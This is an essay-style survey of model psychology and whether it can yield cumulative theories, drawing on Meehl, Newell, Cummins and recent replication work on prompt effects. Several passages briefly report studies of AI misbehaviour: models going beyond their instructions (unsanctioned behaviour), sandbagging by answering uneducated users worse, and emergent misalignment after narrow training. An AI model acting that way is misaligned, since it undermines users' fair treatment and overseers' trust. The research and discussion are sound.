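# Whether the psychology of language models can yield general theories

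## What model psychology studies and what a theory of it would be

Model psychology is the study of how large language models think and tend to behave, mainly through experiments on their outputs. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Experimenters give the models puzzles, questions and invented scenarios, much as psychologists do with people, and have reported many regularities, some of them surprising. Some researchers think general theories already connect many of these findings and predict new ones. Others see a list of separate results, some of which disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

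The disagreement matters because models change quickly and nobody can test every model in every situation. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, researchers turned classic laboratory experiments into text and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 showed priming (an earlier stimulus influences the response to a later one), the distance effect (two numbers are easier to compare the further apart they are), and two more effects that link numbers with position in space and with physical size. It did not show anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4 while the researchers were still writing, and they had to leave open whether the effects would be larger or smaller there. They couldn't tell from the GPT-3 results alone, but a theory of why GPT-3 showed the four effects might have let them predict it.

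*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) starts from the general problem of how to know what a model will do in situations that nobody can evaluate directly. For example, a developer would like to know before release whether an assistant will go beyond its instructions in a setting that no test covered.

### From base model to assistant

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in documents from a very large corpus of books, news articles, code and forum threads. A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on a research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting text well takes considerable ability. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David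 to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona.

Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because many documents do. Prompting alone can turn it into a rudimentary assistant. The experimenter lays out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into a proper assistant. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones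 less likely. Post-training can also add skills. *The Persona Selection Model* gives the example of the special syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no character in the pre-training corpus would know.

The Assistant, with a capital letter, is the persona whose replies a chat model produces, while an AI assistant is the whole system that a customer uses. This distinction, which doesn't arise in human psychology, makes it unclear what an experiment is about. When a chat model states a preference, the finding might concern the Assistant or the network that computes the reply. The persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' account on which post-training selects and refines a persona learned in pre-training, favors the first reading. In a forum discussion of *Large Language Model Psychology*, one commenter objected to a definition of the field that covered only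 characters, since researchers also want to know when a model makes mistakes and what the mistakes imply about the underlying algorithm. Model psychology in the broad sense studies both the persona and the network.

### What an experimenter can do

The cheapest tool is the prompt. An experimenter writes two versions of an input that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, did this with sentences that trip people up, such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle." Readers take the vet to be what the dog scratched and stumble at "took off"; a comma after "scratched" removes the trouble. A network has no reading time to measure, so the experimenters used surprisal,

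$$S = -\log_2 p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to a word in the light of everything before it. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10. All four networks in the study gave higher surprisal at "took off" when the comma was missing. The experimenters then swapped "scratched" for "struggled", a verb that takes no object and so should mislead nobody who knows how it works. The stumble shrank reliably in only two networks, the two with by far the most training text.

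Small changes to a prompt can also undo a result. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve well-known puzzles from cognitive psychology. It solved six, and on the other six it made the mistakes that people commonly make. One of the puzzles shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one face means an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, though most people get this puzzle wrong. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 wrongly chose A and K. They suspected that the training text contained the famous versions of these puzzles, so its correct answers might have been little more than recall.

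Researchers now vary conditions on a much larger scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) changed 12 features, six strategic and six not, across 11 test environments and 23 models, and estimated how much each feature affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. The strategic and non-strategic features mattered about equally. Benchmarking, by contrast, gives every model the same fixed items and counts correct answers. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a correct answer can come from robust reasoning, memorised text or coincidence, and experimenters can tell which only by varying the conditions systematically.

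Questionnaires are the second tool, and a more doubtful one. In the study behind Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, three psychologists compared how seven language models and 70 people described themselves, and the models scored as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that such profiles come largely from the way they are measured. Even a consistent self-description may not be about the model that gives it. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models how often they would behave in some way and how often capable AI assistants in general would. It also compared a model's account of itself with the average of other models' accounts of themselves. It concluded that models have a theory of how AIs behave but none of themselves in particular.

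The other two tools have no close counterpart in human psychology. An experimenter can fine-tune a model, training it a little further on chosen data, and see what else changes. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Fine-tuning also alters the model being studied. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the training changes the behaviour as well.

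Experimenters can also study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, its units take on numerical values called activations, and interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues studied patterns that were strongly active on passages in which people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they added one of these patterns to a chat model's activations, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between pattern and behaviour, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the behaviour change.

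### Effects, theories and formal models

A psychology textbook hosted by Saylor Academy gives the standard definition of a phenomenon, or effect, as a general result that researchers have observed reliably. For example, people do some tasks better and others worse when they are being watched. A single observation does not establish a phenomenon. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a draft checklist for papers on language models, which separates an existence proof, that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time, from any claim that the behaviour would recur. Crediting a model with a capacity or a trait is a general claim, so "GPT-3 can test a conditional rule" goes beyond the existence proof "GPT-3 picked A and 7 on this prompt."

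A theory is a general account of what produces a range of effects, and it explains them by proposing something that nobody has observed directly. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that being watched raises a person's general arousal, and that arousal makes the dominant response, the one the person is already most likely to give, even more likely. The dominant response is correct for a practised task but usually a mistake for an unpractised one, so an audience improves performance on the first and worsens it on the second. Zajonc's theory explains both effects and also applies to cases that nobody has studied. One textbook gives the example of a coach who wonders how a gymnast will do in competition. The theory predicts that she will do better in front of a crowd if she usually performs without mistakes, and worse if she usually makes many.

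Two theories can fit the same effects. Zajonc's theory attributes the effects of an audience to arousal from the mere presence of other people, while a rival attributes them to anxiety about being evaluated. The theories make different predictions about an audience that cannot judge the performance, such as a blindfolded one. The effects should persist if Zajonc's theory is right and disappear if the rival is.

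A formal model is a theory written as equations or as a program, so that anyone can compute its predictions. (A language model is a different thing, despite the shared word.) For a toy version of Zajonc's theory, suppose that a gymnast makes either the correct move or one particular error. Let $d$ stand for how much better practised the correct move is than the error, with a negative value for a beginner, and let $a$ stand for arousal. The probability of the correct move could then be

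$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-ad}}.$$

If an audience doubles $a$ from 1 to 2, a gymnast with $d = 1$ goes from 73% correct to 88%, and a beginner with $d = -1$ falls from 27% to 12%. A gymnast with $d = 3$ rises only from 95% to nearly 100%. The equation therefore implies that an audience should help moderately practised gymnasts more than nearly perfect ones, which the verbal theory left open. This prediction may well be false, but a coach could test it by timing and scoring gymnasts.

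A finding replicates if running the same study again gives the same result. It transfers if it holds under changed conditions, which in research on language models means a different model, prompt, language or task. The textbook treats both as replication, but research on the audience effect shows why it helps to separate them. Early studies found that people did better when watched, and some later ones found the opposite. The effect had failed to transfer from practised tasks to unpractised ones, which looked like a failure to replicate. Zajonc got his theory by working out that the results depended on whether the task was practised.

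Binz and Schulz switched off the randomness in GPT-3's output, so an exact rerun on the same model should return the same answers. Such a replication takes almost no effort and is weak evidence. Putting the same four cards in a different order was a harder test, and GPT-3 failed it.

### The field from 2016 to 2026

Researchers were using psychologists' experiments on language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Futrell and colleagues credit the approach to Linzen and colleagues, who in 2016 tested whether a neural network had learned that "the key to the cabinets" goes with "was" rather than "were". Those early studies were about grammar. In 2022 Binz and Schulz extended the method to decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. Besides the twelve puzzles, they gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles. It did better than chance but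 worse than people, and it showed three of the six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in human choices.

Thilo Hagendorff gave the field its name in March 2023, when he posted the first version of *Machine Psychology* (2023), which proposed using psychological methods to study the emerging abilities and behaviour of language models. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) later raised doubts about the instruments in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, which asked what requirements a test designed for humans has to meet before researchers use it on a language model.

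By 2026 much of the interest had moved from what models can do to what they are inclined to do, and some experimenters were asking for theory. Järviniemi and colleagues end the summary of their 23-model study by calling the development of theoretical frameworks and cognitive models of AI decision-making that experiments can test a key direction for research. Marks and colleagues want theories that predict how well "current and future AI systems" will be aligned, meaning how closely their conduct will match what people intend. Neither group claims to have finished this work, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their own account is.

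### Five views and three questions

One view is that the field collects effects faster than it explains them, and so risks the trouble that made human psychology lose much of its confidence in its own theories. Defenders of persona accounts think they already have a general theory, because the idea that an AI assistant is a character the model has learned to play explains many otherwise unrelated results. Other researchers would rather have theories of training, because an account of one particular model stops applying once that model is replaced. Others want to start with natural history, meaning systematic observation and classification of behaviour, before anyone proposes explanations. And some think verbal accounts are too loose to test until someone turns them into formal models. The five views differ on three questions of evidence. The first is whether persona accounts predict results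 or only explain them afterwards. The second is why training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. The third is whether findings from one model or task carry over to others.

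## How psychology came to doubt its own theories

In the early 2010s, psychologists found that other laboratories could not reproduce many published results. Doubts about psychology's theories are much older than this replication crisis and extend to results that replicate well. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, raised such doubts for more than twenty years.

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, described the usual career of a theory in social, personality and clinical psychology. Psychologists greet it with enthusiasm and apply it to many topics. Defenders explain away inconsistent results one at a time, and eventually people lose interest without having refuted the theory or built it into established knowledge. When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of "level of aspiration", meaning what people demand of themselves.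 Psychologists expected it to explain everything from mental illness to politics, but by 1978 textbooks gave it a couple of sentences or left it out. In the 1960s the fashionable topic was "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals do. Meehl quoted a review of 196 papers, which concluded that after ten years nobody knew how the risk-taking of real groups compared with that of individuals. Meehl (1990) repeated this account and expressly set aside whether psychology's findings replicate worse than those of chemistry or astronomy.

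Meehl listed twenty features that make human minds hard to study, so he didn't blame psychologists' carelessness alone. For example, the events that shaped someone's personality often go unrecorded, and ethics rules out some of the experiments that would settle a question. Experimenters who study a language model avoid some of these difficulties, since they can run the same model from the same starting point as often as they like. But Meehl also thought that the way psychologists tested their theories made things worse, and researchers who study language models could more easily repeat that mistake.

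### Tests that almost any theory passes

In a typical experiment, a theory implies that one group will score higher than another on some measure. The researcher assumes the null hypothesis, that the groups do not really differ, and works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one she observed. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, she rejects the null hypothesis and counts the result as support for the theory.

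Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that the null hypothesis is almost never true, because any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost anything. He and David Lykken were then analysing data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. The data covered 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the pairs of variables showed a statistically significant relationship. With enough participants a researcher will nearly always find some difference, so a theory only has to predict the direction correctly. Meehl imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another at random, and pointed out that the predicted direction would still be right half the time. He compared such a success to a weather theory correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains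 on half the days of the month.

Bayes' rule shows how little a success like this is worth. Let $P(T)$ be the belief in a theory before the test, and let $q$ be the chance that a false theory passes. If a true theory always passes, belief after a pass is

$$P(T \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(T)}{P(T) + q\,(1 - P(T))}.$$

If belief in a theory starts at 0.1 and false theories pass a test half the time, a pass raises that belief to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. If false theories pass only one time in twenty, a pass raises it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 0.69. It takes more than four independent passes of the easy test to match one pass of the hard test, and experiments from one laboratory using one method are seldom independent.

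A prediction is risky if it would probably fail were the theory false. In 1978 Meehl ranked some forecasts of next April's weather by risk. A correct forecast of some rain during the month would impress nobody, and a correct forecast of rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days might be a lucky guess. Naming the 7 days is much riskier, since someone who knew there would be 7 wet days and guessed blindly which ones would be right about once in two million tries. If the forecast also got the number of inches right for each day, people would think the theory had considerable merit. Meehl took this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. He noted that Bayesians, who disagree with Popper about much else, reach the same advice.

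Meehl's paradox is that better experiments make a psychologist's theory easier to confirm. A physicist's theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise instrument makes it harder for a wrong theory to pass by luck. A psychologist's theory usually predicts only "more" or "less", and a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose a true theory would produce a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread), while a worthless theory would still be tested against a real difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, equally likely to go either way. The figures below use the usual 5% threshold and a starting belief in the theory of 0.1 again.

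| People per group | Chance that a worthless theory passes | Chance that a true theory passes | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 500 | 24% | nearly 100% | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 50% | nearly 100% | 0.18 |

The researcher with 5,000 people per group has by far the best data. She could easily tell whether the difference was half a standard deviation or a tenth, but a test of direction alone ignores this. Psychologists can escape the paradox by saying in advance what size of difference the theory requires and how close the result must come to it. In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley proposed a remedy of this kind in reply to Meehl and called it the good-enough principle.

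Predicting a number doesn't require a theory as exact as those of physics. Meehl conjectured that a single dominant gene makes people liable to schizophrenia, in which case about half of patients' siblings should carry it. If a psychological test picks out a proportion $p_s$ of carriers and a proportion $p_n$ of everyone else, it should pick out

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}p_s + \tfrac{1}{2}p_n$$

of the siblings. With invented values of 80% and 10%, that is 45%. A rival theory on which only a fifth of siblings share the liability would give 24%. Meehl admitted that his estimates of $p_s$ and $p_n$ would be rough and somewhat biased, but even rough estimates can tell 45% from 24%.

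### Assumptions that take the blame

If a theory implies a result and the result does not occur, the theory is false. But as Meehl pointed out in 1978, hardly any theory implies a result by itself. The prediction also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests, and on the experiment being set up correctly. A failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of the theory, the auxiliary hypotheses and the setup is wrong.

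Meehl imagined a psychologist who wants to test a theory about how social fear affects vision. He picks out shy young men with a questionnaire and tells an attractive assistant to be hostile to them. If the men's vision doesn't change, the theory may be false. But perhaps the questionnaire doesn't measure shyness, or the assistant didn't frighten anyone, or she didn't act as instructed. Researchers who give personality questionnaires to language models rely on similar assumptions.

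An example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose someone believes a theory with probability 0.69, and the theory makes a prediction that would succeed one time in twenty if the theory were false. The test relies on a questionnaire that has a 0.6 chance of being valid. If the questionnaire is invalid, a true theory would do no better than a false one. When the prediction fails, belief in the theory falls to 0.47, whereas it would have fallen to zero if the questionnaire were certain to be valid. Belief in the questionnaire falls from 0.6 to 0.32, so a defender who blames the questionnaire has a reasonable case. But doubt about the questionnaire also weakens the support that a successful prediction gives the theory. If belief in the theory had started at 0.1, a success would have raised it to only 0.58, compared with 0.69 if the questionnaire were certain to be valid.

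Chemists and astronomers face the same problem, but they can usually check their instruments separately. Physicists use a cyclotron to study the same well-tested physics that explains how it works. But a theory of social fear doesn't help establish that a shyness questionnaire is valid. Meehl had described in 1967 how a researcher can blame an assumption for the failure of one experiment, then test that assumption in the next, which brings in new doubtful assumptions. The researcher can continue like this through a long and respectable career without ever testing the theory.

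### Either-or questions that never get settled

Meehl was complaining about the softer parts of psychology. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence and of the study of thought as information processing, had the same worry about some of the best laboratory work in the field. In Newell (1972), *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he commented on the papers at a symposium. He admired them, but asked what psychology would have if the researchers kept producing such papers until they retired.

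In a few minutes Newell listed 59 effects that psychologists were then studying, and he had no doubt that they were real. He also listed 24 either-or questions that psychologists used to explain them, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory store or two. Experimenters who found an effect would ask which side of one of these questions it supported, as if science were a game of twenty questions in which each answer halves the possibilities. Newell thought the questions never got answered. For example, when people hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report all of one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Experimenters had written hundreds of papers over eighteen years about why. While Newell was preparing his comments, a new explanation appeared in the journal *Science*,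 and he was confident that it wouldn't settle the matter either.

He had two main reasons. The first was that people can do the same task in different ways, depending on their goals and on small details of the task, and an experimenter who doesn't know which method they are using can always propose another. Averaging over people who use different methods can even create a regularity that describes none of them. If each person learns something in one sudden jump, but at different moments, the averaged data show smooth and gradual learning. The second reason was that experimenters kept only the answer to an either-or question and dropped the details, so nobody could tell whether two studies agreed. A single new result could therefore also challenge one part of a large body of findings without having to fit the rest.

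Newell proposed three remedies, each meant to make psychologists' findings fit together. Psychologists could write a program that carries out a whole task, rather than diagram a few of its stages. They could pick one complicated task, such as chess, and make every study contribute to an account of it. Or they could build a single program that does many small tasks, following the instructions for each. He thought artificial intelligence already accumulated results this way, because new programs kept appearing that did everything earlier ones did and more.

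### Names in place of explanations

The philosopher Robert Cummins thought that established effects, like those on Newell's list, don't explain anything. One of his examples in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (Cummins, 2000) is the McGurk effect, in which someone who watches a speaking mouth tends to hear the consonant that the mouth appears to make. Nobody thinks that the McGurk effect explains why a particular person heard that consonant, because the effect is simply the fact that people tend to hear it. Cummins compared this to Molière's joke about doctors who say that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. He concluded that psychology's so-called laws describe effects that still need explaining. Psychologists have found a great many effects but have explained rather few of them.

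Cummins thought that a real explanation shows how a system is put together and how its parts produce what it does. For example, an assembly line makes a car because each station does a simple job and the jobs come in the right order. He thought psychology should mainly explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language, and that effects matter mostly as evidence about how those capacities work. Suppose one machine multiplies by the method children learn at school, and another adds repeatedly, so it takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Their answers are identical, and only the timing shows that they work differently. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because someone could build a third machine that multiplies by the school method but delays its answers to imitate the adder.

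Some explanations in psychology fall short even of a well-described effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes three things that psychologists use in place of theories. The first is a word broad enough to fit anything. Psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain why people expect black after a run of reds at roulette, and also why they expect another success after a run of successful shots at basketball. The word can explain opposite beliefs because it refers to a different similarity in each case. The second is a restatement, such as explaining that people divide money equally because they are averse to inequality. The third is Newell's list of oppositions, which had returned in the theory that the mind has a fast "System 1" and a slow "System 2". After the fact, a psychologist can attribute almost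 any behaviour to one system or the other.

Labels do less harm when researchers measure what they refer to. Psychologists had used "availability" to explain people's judgments of how often things happen. The word sometimes meant how many examples come to mind and sometimes how easily they do. When Sedlmeier and colleagues measured both, the two differed, and neither correlated with people's judgments.

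### Why replication does not supply a theory

The replication crisis led psychologists to adopt stricter methods, such as publishing an analysis plan before collecting data and having several laboratories repeat the same study. Some thought this would not be enough. The Psychonomic Society's *#PSBigData*, a post about the theory crisis, cites a 2013 manuscript by Hasselman and colleagues titled "So you confirmed, replicated and emptied your file drawer—now what?"

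The best-known example is ego depletion, the finding that people do worse at a task that needs self-control, such as a hard puzzle, if they have just done another, such as resisting cookies. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that all self-control uses up the same limited resource, and hundreds of studies seemed to support them. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) recount in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that many laboratories repeated one version of the experiment in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Even a large effect would not have established the theory, because a rival theory that attributes the effect to a loss of motivation and a shift of attention fits the same data. Nobody had clearly defined self-control or shown that the tasks affected it. Resisting cookies may also make people annoyed or bored, so a reliable effect would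 not show that self-control was the cause.

Eronen and Bringmann want psychologists to establish more solid effects, because these limit which theories are possible. Researchers would still have to think of a good theory. The theories of Copernicus and Galileo had to fit centuries of observations of the planets, and Darwin's had to fit the fossil record, the breeding of pigeons and the distribution of birds on the Galápagos, among much else. Psychologists in many areas have few findings as firm as these, but they have established many of the biases in human judgment beyond serious doubt. The theories that explain those biases remain in dispute.

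In *A problem in theory*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019) argue that a large part of the replication crisis comes from the lack of a general framework that would produce hypotheses in many different areas. Without one, researchers test whatever their own intuition and culture suggest, and they can't tell which findings are surprising enough to need extra checking. Suppose that 1 in 10 hypotheses is true, and that tests detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 45 false ones would pass, so more than a third of the positive results would be wrong. If a good theory led researchers to hypotheses of which half were true, the same tests would pass 400 true ones and 25 false ones, and only about 6% of the positive results would be wrong.

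Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky, whose 2019 article called for psychologists to address a "theory crisis", thought that most theories are too vague to yield precise predictions. A vague theory doesn't really imply the hypothesis being tested, so neither a positive nor a negative result is much evidence about the theory. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) applied this concern to research on neural networks, warning machine-learning researchers against mistaking experience and intuition for theory. It also recommended Cummins as a guide for anyone who wants to explain a large network's behaviour without first working out the mathematics of its parts.

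### Whether theory is really at fault

*There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* (2025) grants that psychology's theories fall short, but denies that this is a crisis. It argues that psychologists have known about the shortcomings for decades, and that the shortcomings are permanent because human behaviour is too complex for theories that are both general and exact. It also questions whether most of the proposed remedies are feasible. Meehl's twenty difficulties partly support this view. If it is right, psychologists should judge their theories by a lower standard than physicists use. Precise theories would still be better than vague ones, because even a modest theory can make some predictions that would probably fail if it were false.

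Others think that measurement is a more basic problem than theory. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, cite an analysis of a database of psychological tests that found more than 38,000 distinct constructs, the traits and states that tests claim to measure. Researchers had used many of them only once or twice. Eronen and Bringmann add that two people can both be diagnosed with major depression without sharing a single symptom. They also cite a review by Flake and colleagues of a random sample of articles from a leading journal, most of which gave no evidence that their tests measured what they were meant to. Even a carefully developed theory about such constructs can hardly do well, so Eronen and Bringmann doubt that writing theories as equations will help much. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why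 formal modelling cannot solve it*, thinks it might make matters worse.

In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Tal Yarkoni argued that psychologists routinely make claims about people and situations in general when their statistics cover only the particular stimuli and tasks they used. Suppose that the effect of some kind of picture varies from one picture to the next, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher who shows a single picture to thousands of people will measure that picture's effect very precisely, and it will be positive half the time. A directional claim about such pictures in general would therefore pass its test half the time even though it is false, which is Meehl's problem in another form. Testing more people would not help, but with twenty pictures the average effect would typically be within about 0.07 of zero. An experimenter who runs one prompt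 thousands of times through a language model has the same problem as the researcher with one picture.

The journal printed more than thirty commentaries alongside Yarkoni's article, with titles ranging from "We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis" to "There is no generalizability crisis". One of them, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2022), argues that generality comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, not from observing an effect in many settings. It adds that people's behaviour changes when their knowledge changes, so past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology.

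The research on audiences supports both varying the materials and building theories. If psychologists had simply averaged results across more tasks, the gains on practised tasks and the losses on unpractised ones would have partly cancelled out, and they might have concluded that an audience makes little difference. Zajonc's theory explained why audiences improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, but he would have had no such difference to explain if everyone had used the same practised task. Varying the materials shows where an effect stops, but we need a theory to predict what will happen with materials nobody has tried.

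### Criteria for a cumulative science

The critics disagree about what caused the problems and how to fix them, but their complaints imply five criteria for judging whether a field's theories are working. The theories should make risky predictions, apply broadly, rely on few free assumptions, rule out rival theories, and produce results that build on each other.

A theory's prediction is risky if it would probably fail were the theory false, and if researchers state it before they see the data. But predicting something is different from explaining it. Cummins points out that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that his explanation did not improve the tables. Physicists understand why a falling leaf swirls but could not forecast its path. A good theory of language models would not have to predict every reply, but it would have to predict something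 that its rivals do not, such as which changes in training alter a behaviour.

A theory's scope is the range of different effects it explains, especially effects nobody had in mind when they proposed it. Scope counts in a theory's favour only if the theory could have been wrong about each effect. "Representativeness" has wide scope in the sense that psychologists can apply it to almost anything, but nothing people expected of the next roulette spin or basketball shot would have counted against it.

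Free assumptions are ones a researcher can choose after seeing the result. Suppose an experiment has three yes-or-no outcomes, and so eight possible patterns. A theory with no free assumptions fits one of them. With one assumption that can go either way, it may fit two, and with three such assumptions it may fit all eight, and then the experiment cannot test it. Assumptions are unavoidable, as Meehl's example of the shy young men shows, but researchers can fix them in advance or check them in separate experiments. Newell praised a study of mental multiplication for checking them separately. The study's model had half a dozen or more adjustable quantities, such as how long a transfer from memory takes, and the researcher measured each in its own small experiment before using the model to predict how long people would take to multiply.

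An experiment rules out a rival theory when the rival predicted a different result from the one observed. Results that fitted the limited-resource theory of self-control gave it little support, because the motivation theory fitted them too. In the physicist John Platt's method of strong inference, every experiment is designed to rule out a rival. Newell's complaint is a warning about how to use this method, since researchers can spend decades choosing between two vague options without ruling anything out.

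Results build on each other when later work depends on earlier work in detail. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus treated memory as a single thing. Later psychologists separated memory for facts and events, which people can put into words, from other kinds, such as memory for skills. They then divided the first kind into memory for general facts and memory for personal experiences. They still argue over these categories and revise them as evidence comes in. Research on level of aspiration produced many papers, but psychologists could drop the subject without revising anything else.

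## The case that the field is collecting effects

Sceptics think that research on language models has begun to go the same way. They say researchers typically give the newest model a psychological test designed for people and report only whether it passed. Then someone else changes the wording and gets the opposite result. Before anyone has worked out why, the developer releases another model, and researchers start again with that one. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, compared checking such claims to the punishment of the Danaides in Greek myth, who have to fill a basin that has holes in it. By the time someone shows that a system lacks some ability, people are already claiming that a newer system has it.

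Some defenders of this research share part of the worry. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, suspected that people rarely state their hypotheses in enough detail for anyone to know what evidence would count for or against them. Sceptics claim both that many reported effects are unreliable and that researchers don't use even the reliable ones to test theories, and each claim needs its own evidence. More replication could address the unreliability, but not the problem Newell saw in psychology, since he never doubted that the effects on his list were real.

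### Five effects retested in 2024

Thilo Hagendorff, who gave the field its name, also helped check its reliability. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five claims about how the wording of a prompt affects a model's answers. One claim was that models reason better if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", a form of chain-of-thought prompting. Another, called sandbagging, was that models give worse answers to users described in the prompt as uneducated. The researchers chose 150 questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks, because many benchmark questions were badly written or wrong. In June 2024 they ran all 750 questions on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.

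| Change to the prompt | Original claim | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 36% on average | No change on average |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | Accuracy up 1%, not significant |
| Adding an emotional plea | Performance up 115% | Accuracy up 1%, not significant |
| Describing the user's education | Worse answers for uneducated users | Accuracy down 1% for both kinds of user, not significant |
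| Stating the question twice | Accuracy up 2.7% on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Significant gain on the two Llama 3 models only |

One effect in five reappeared, on two models out of six. The original claim about emotional pleas was at fault, because its 115% gain came from picking the best of eleven phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original study's own results over all eleven, the gain shrank to 2.6%.

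The other failures are harder to interpret, because the researchers used different questions and mostly newer models. They suspect that developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being asked, so that an instruction to do so would add nothing. But GPT-3.5 often doesn't reason this way unasked, and the instruction made no significant difference there either. The original sandbagging study used questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods, while the new one used reasoning problems. And 750 questions are too few to reliably detect a small effect in a single model. If a model answers about 80% of them correctly, a real gain of 2.7 percentage points would be statistically significant only about one time in four. The missing gain on GPT-3.5 from stating a question twice is therefore weak evidence against the original claim, although a gain near 36% would almost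 certainly have been detected.

Four of the five effects are also tricks for getting better answers, so they are little evidence of whether findings on models' biases, beliefs or dispositions would hold up.

Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested, and later evidence is more mixed. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) introduced software for rerunning psychological experiments on models with different prompts, questionnaires and settings. It confirmed some earlier findings, including that models tend to give pro-social answers and that assigning them different personas has a limited overall effect on their answers. But it concluded that existing experiments give a very sparse picture of what models are like.

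People sometimes cite more impressive figures from Cui and colleagues, who ran dozens of published psychology experiments on GPT-4 in place of human participants. It reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that it reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the influence of one factor depends on another. It also produced significant results where the original studies had found none. These figures measure how well GPT-4 imitates people. They don't tell us how many findings about models would replicate, because a finding about GPT-4 could be perfectly repeatable and still differ from what people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also disputes the figures as a measure of imitation, arguing that the agreement fails to generalise, and advises psychologists not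 to use models as participants.

One reply to the sceptics is that the field can correct itself quickly. Vaugrante and colleagues ran their experiments in twelve days, with more than four thousand answers for each version of the prompt, whereas psychologists needed many laboratories to retest ego depletion once. But Yarkoni's objection still applies, so a large number of answers is less reassuring if the prompts hardly vary.

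### Models that change or disappear

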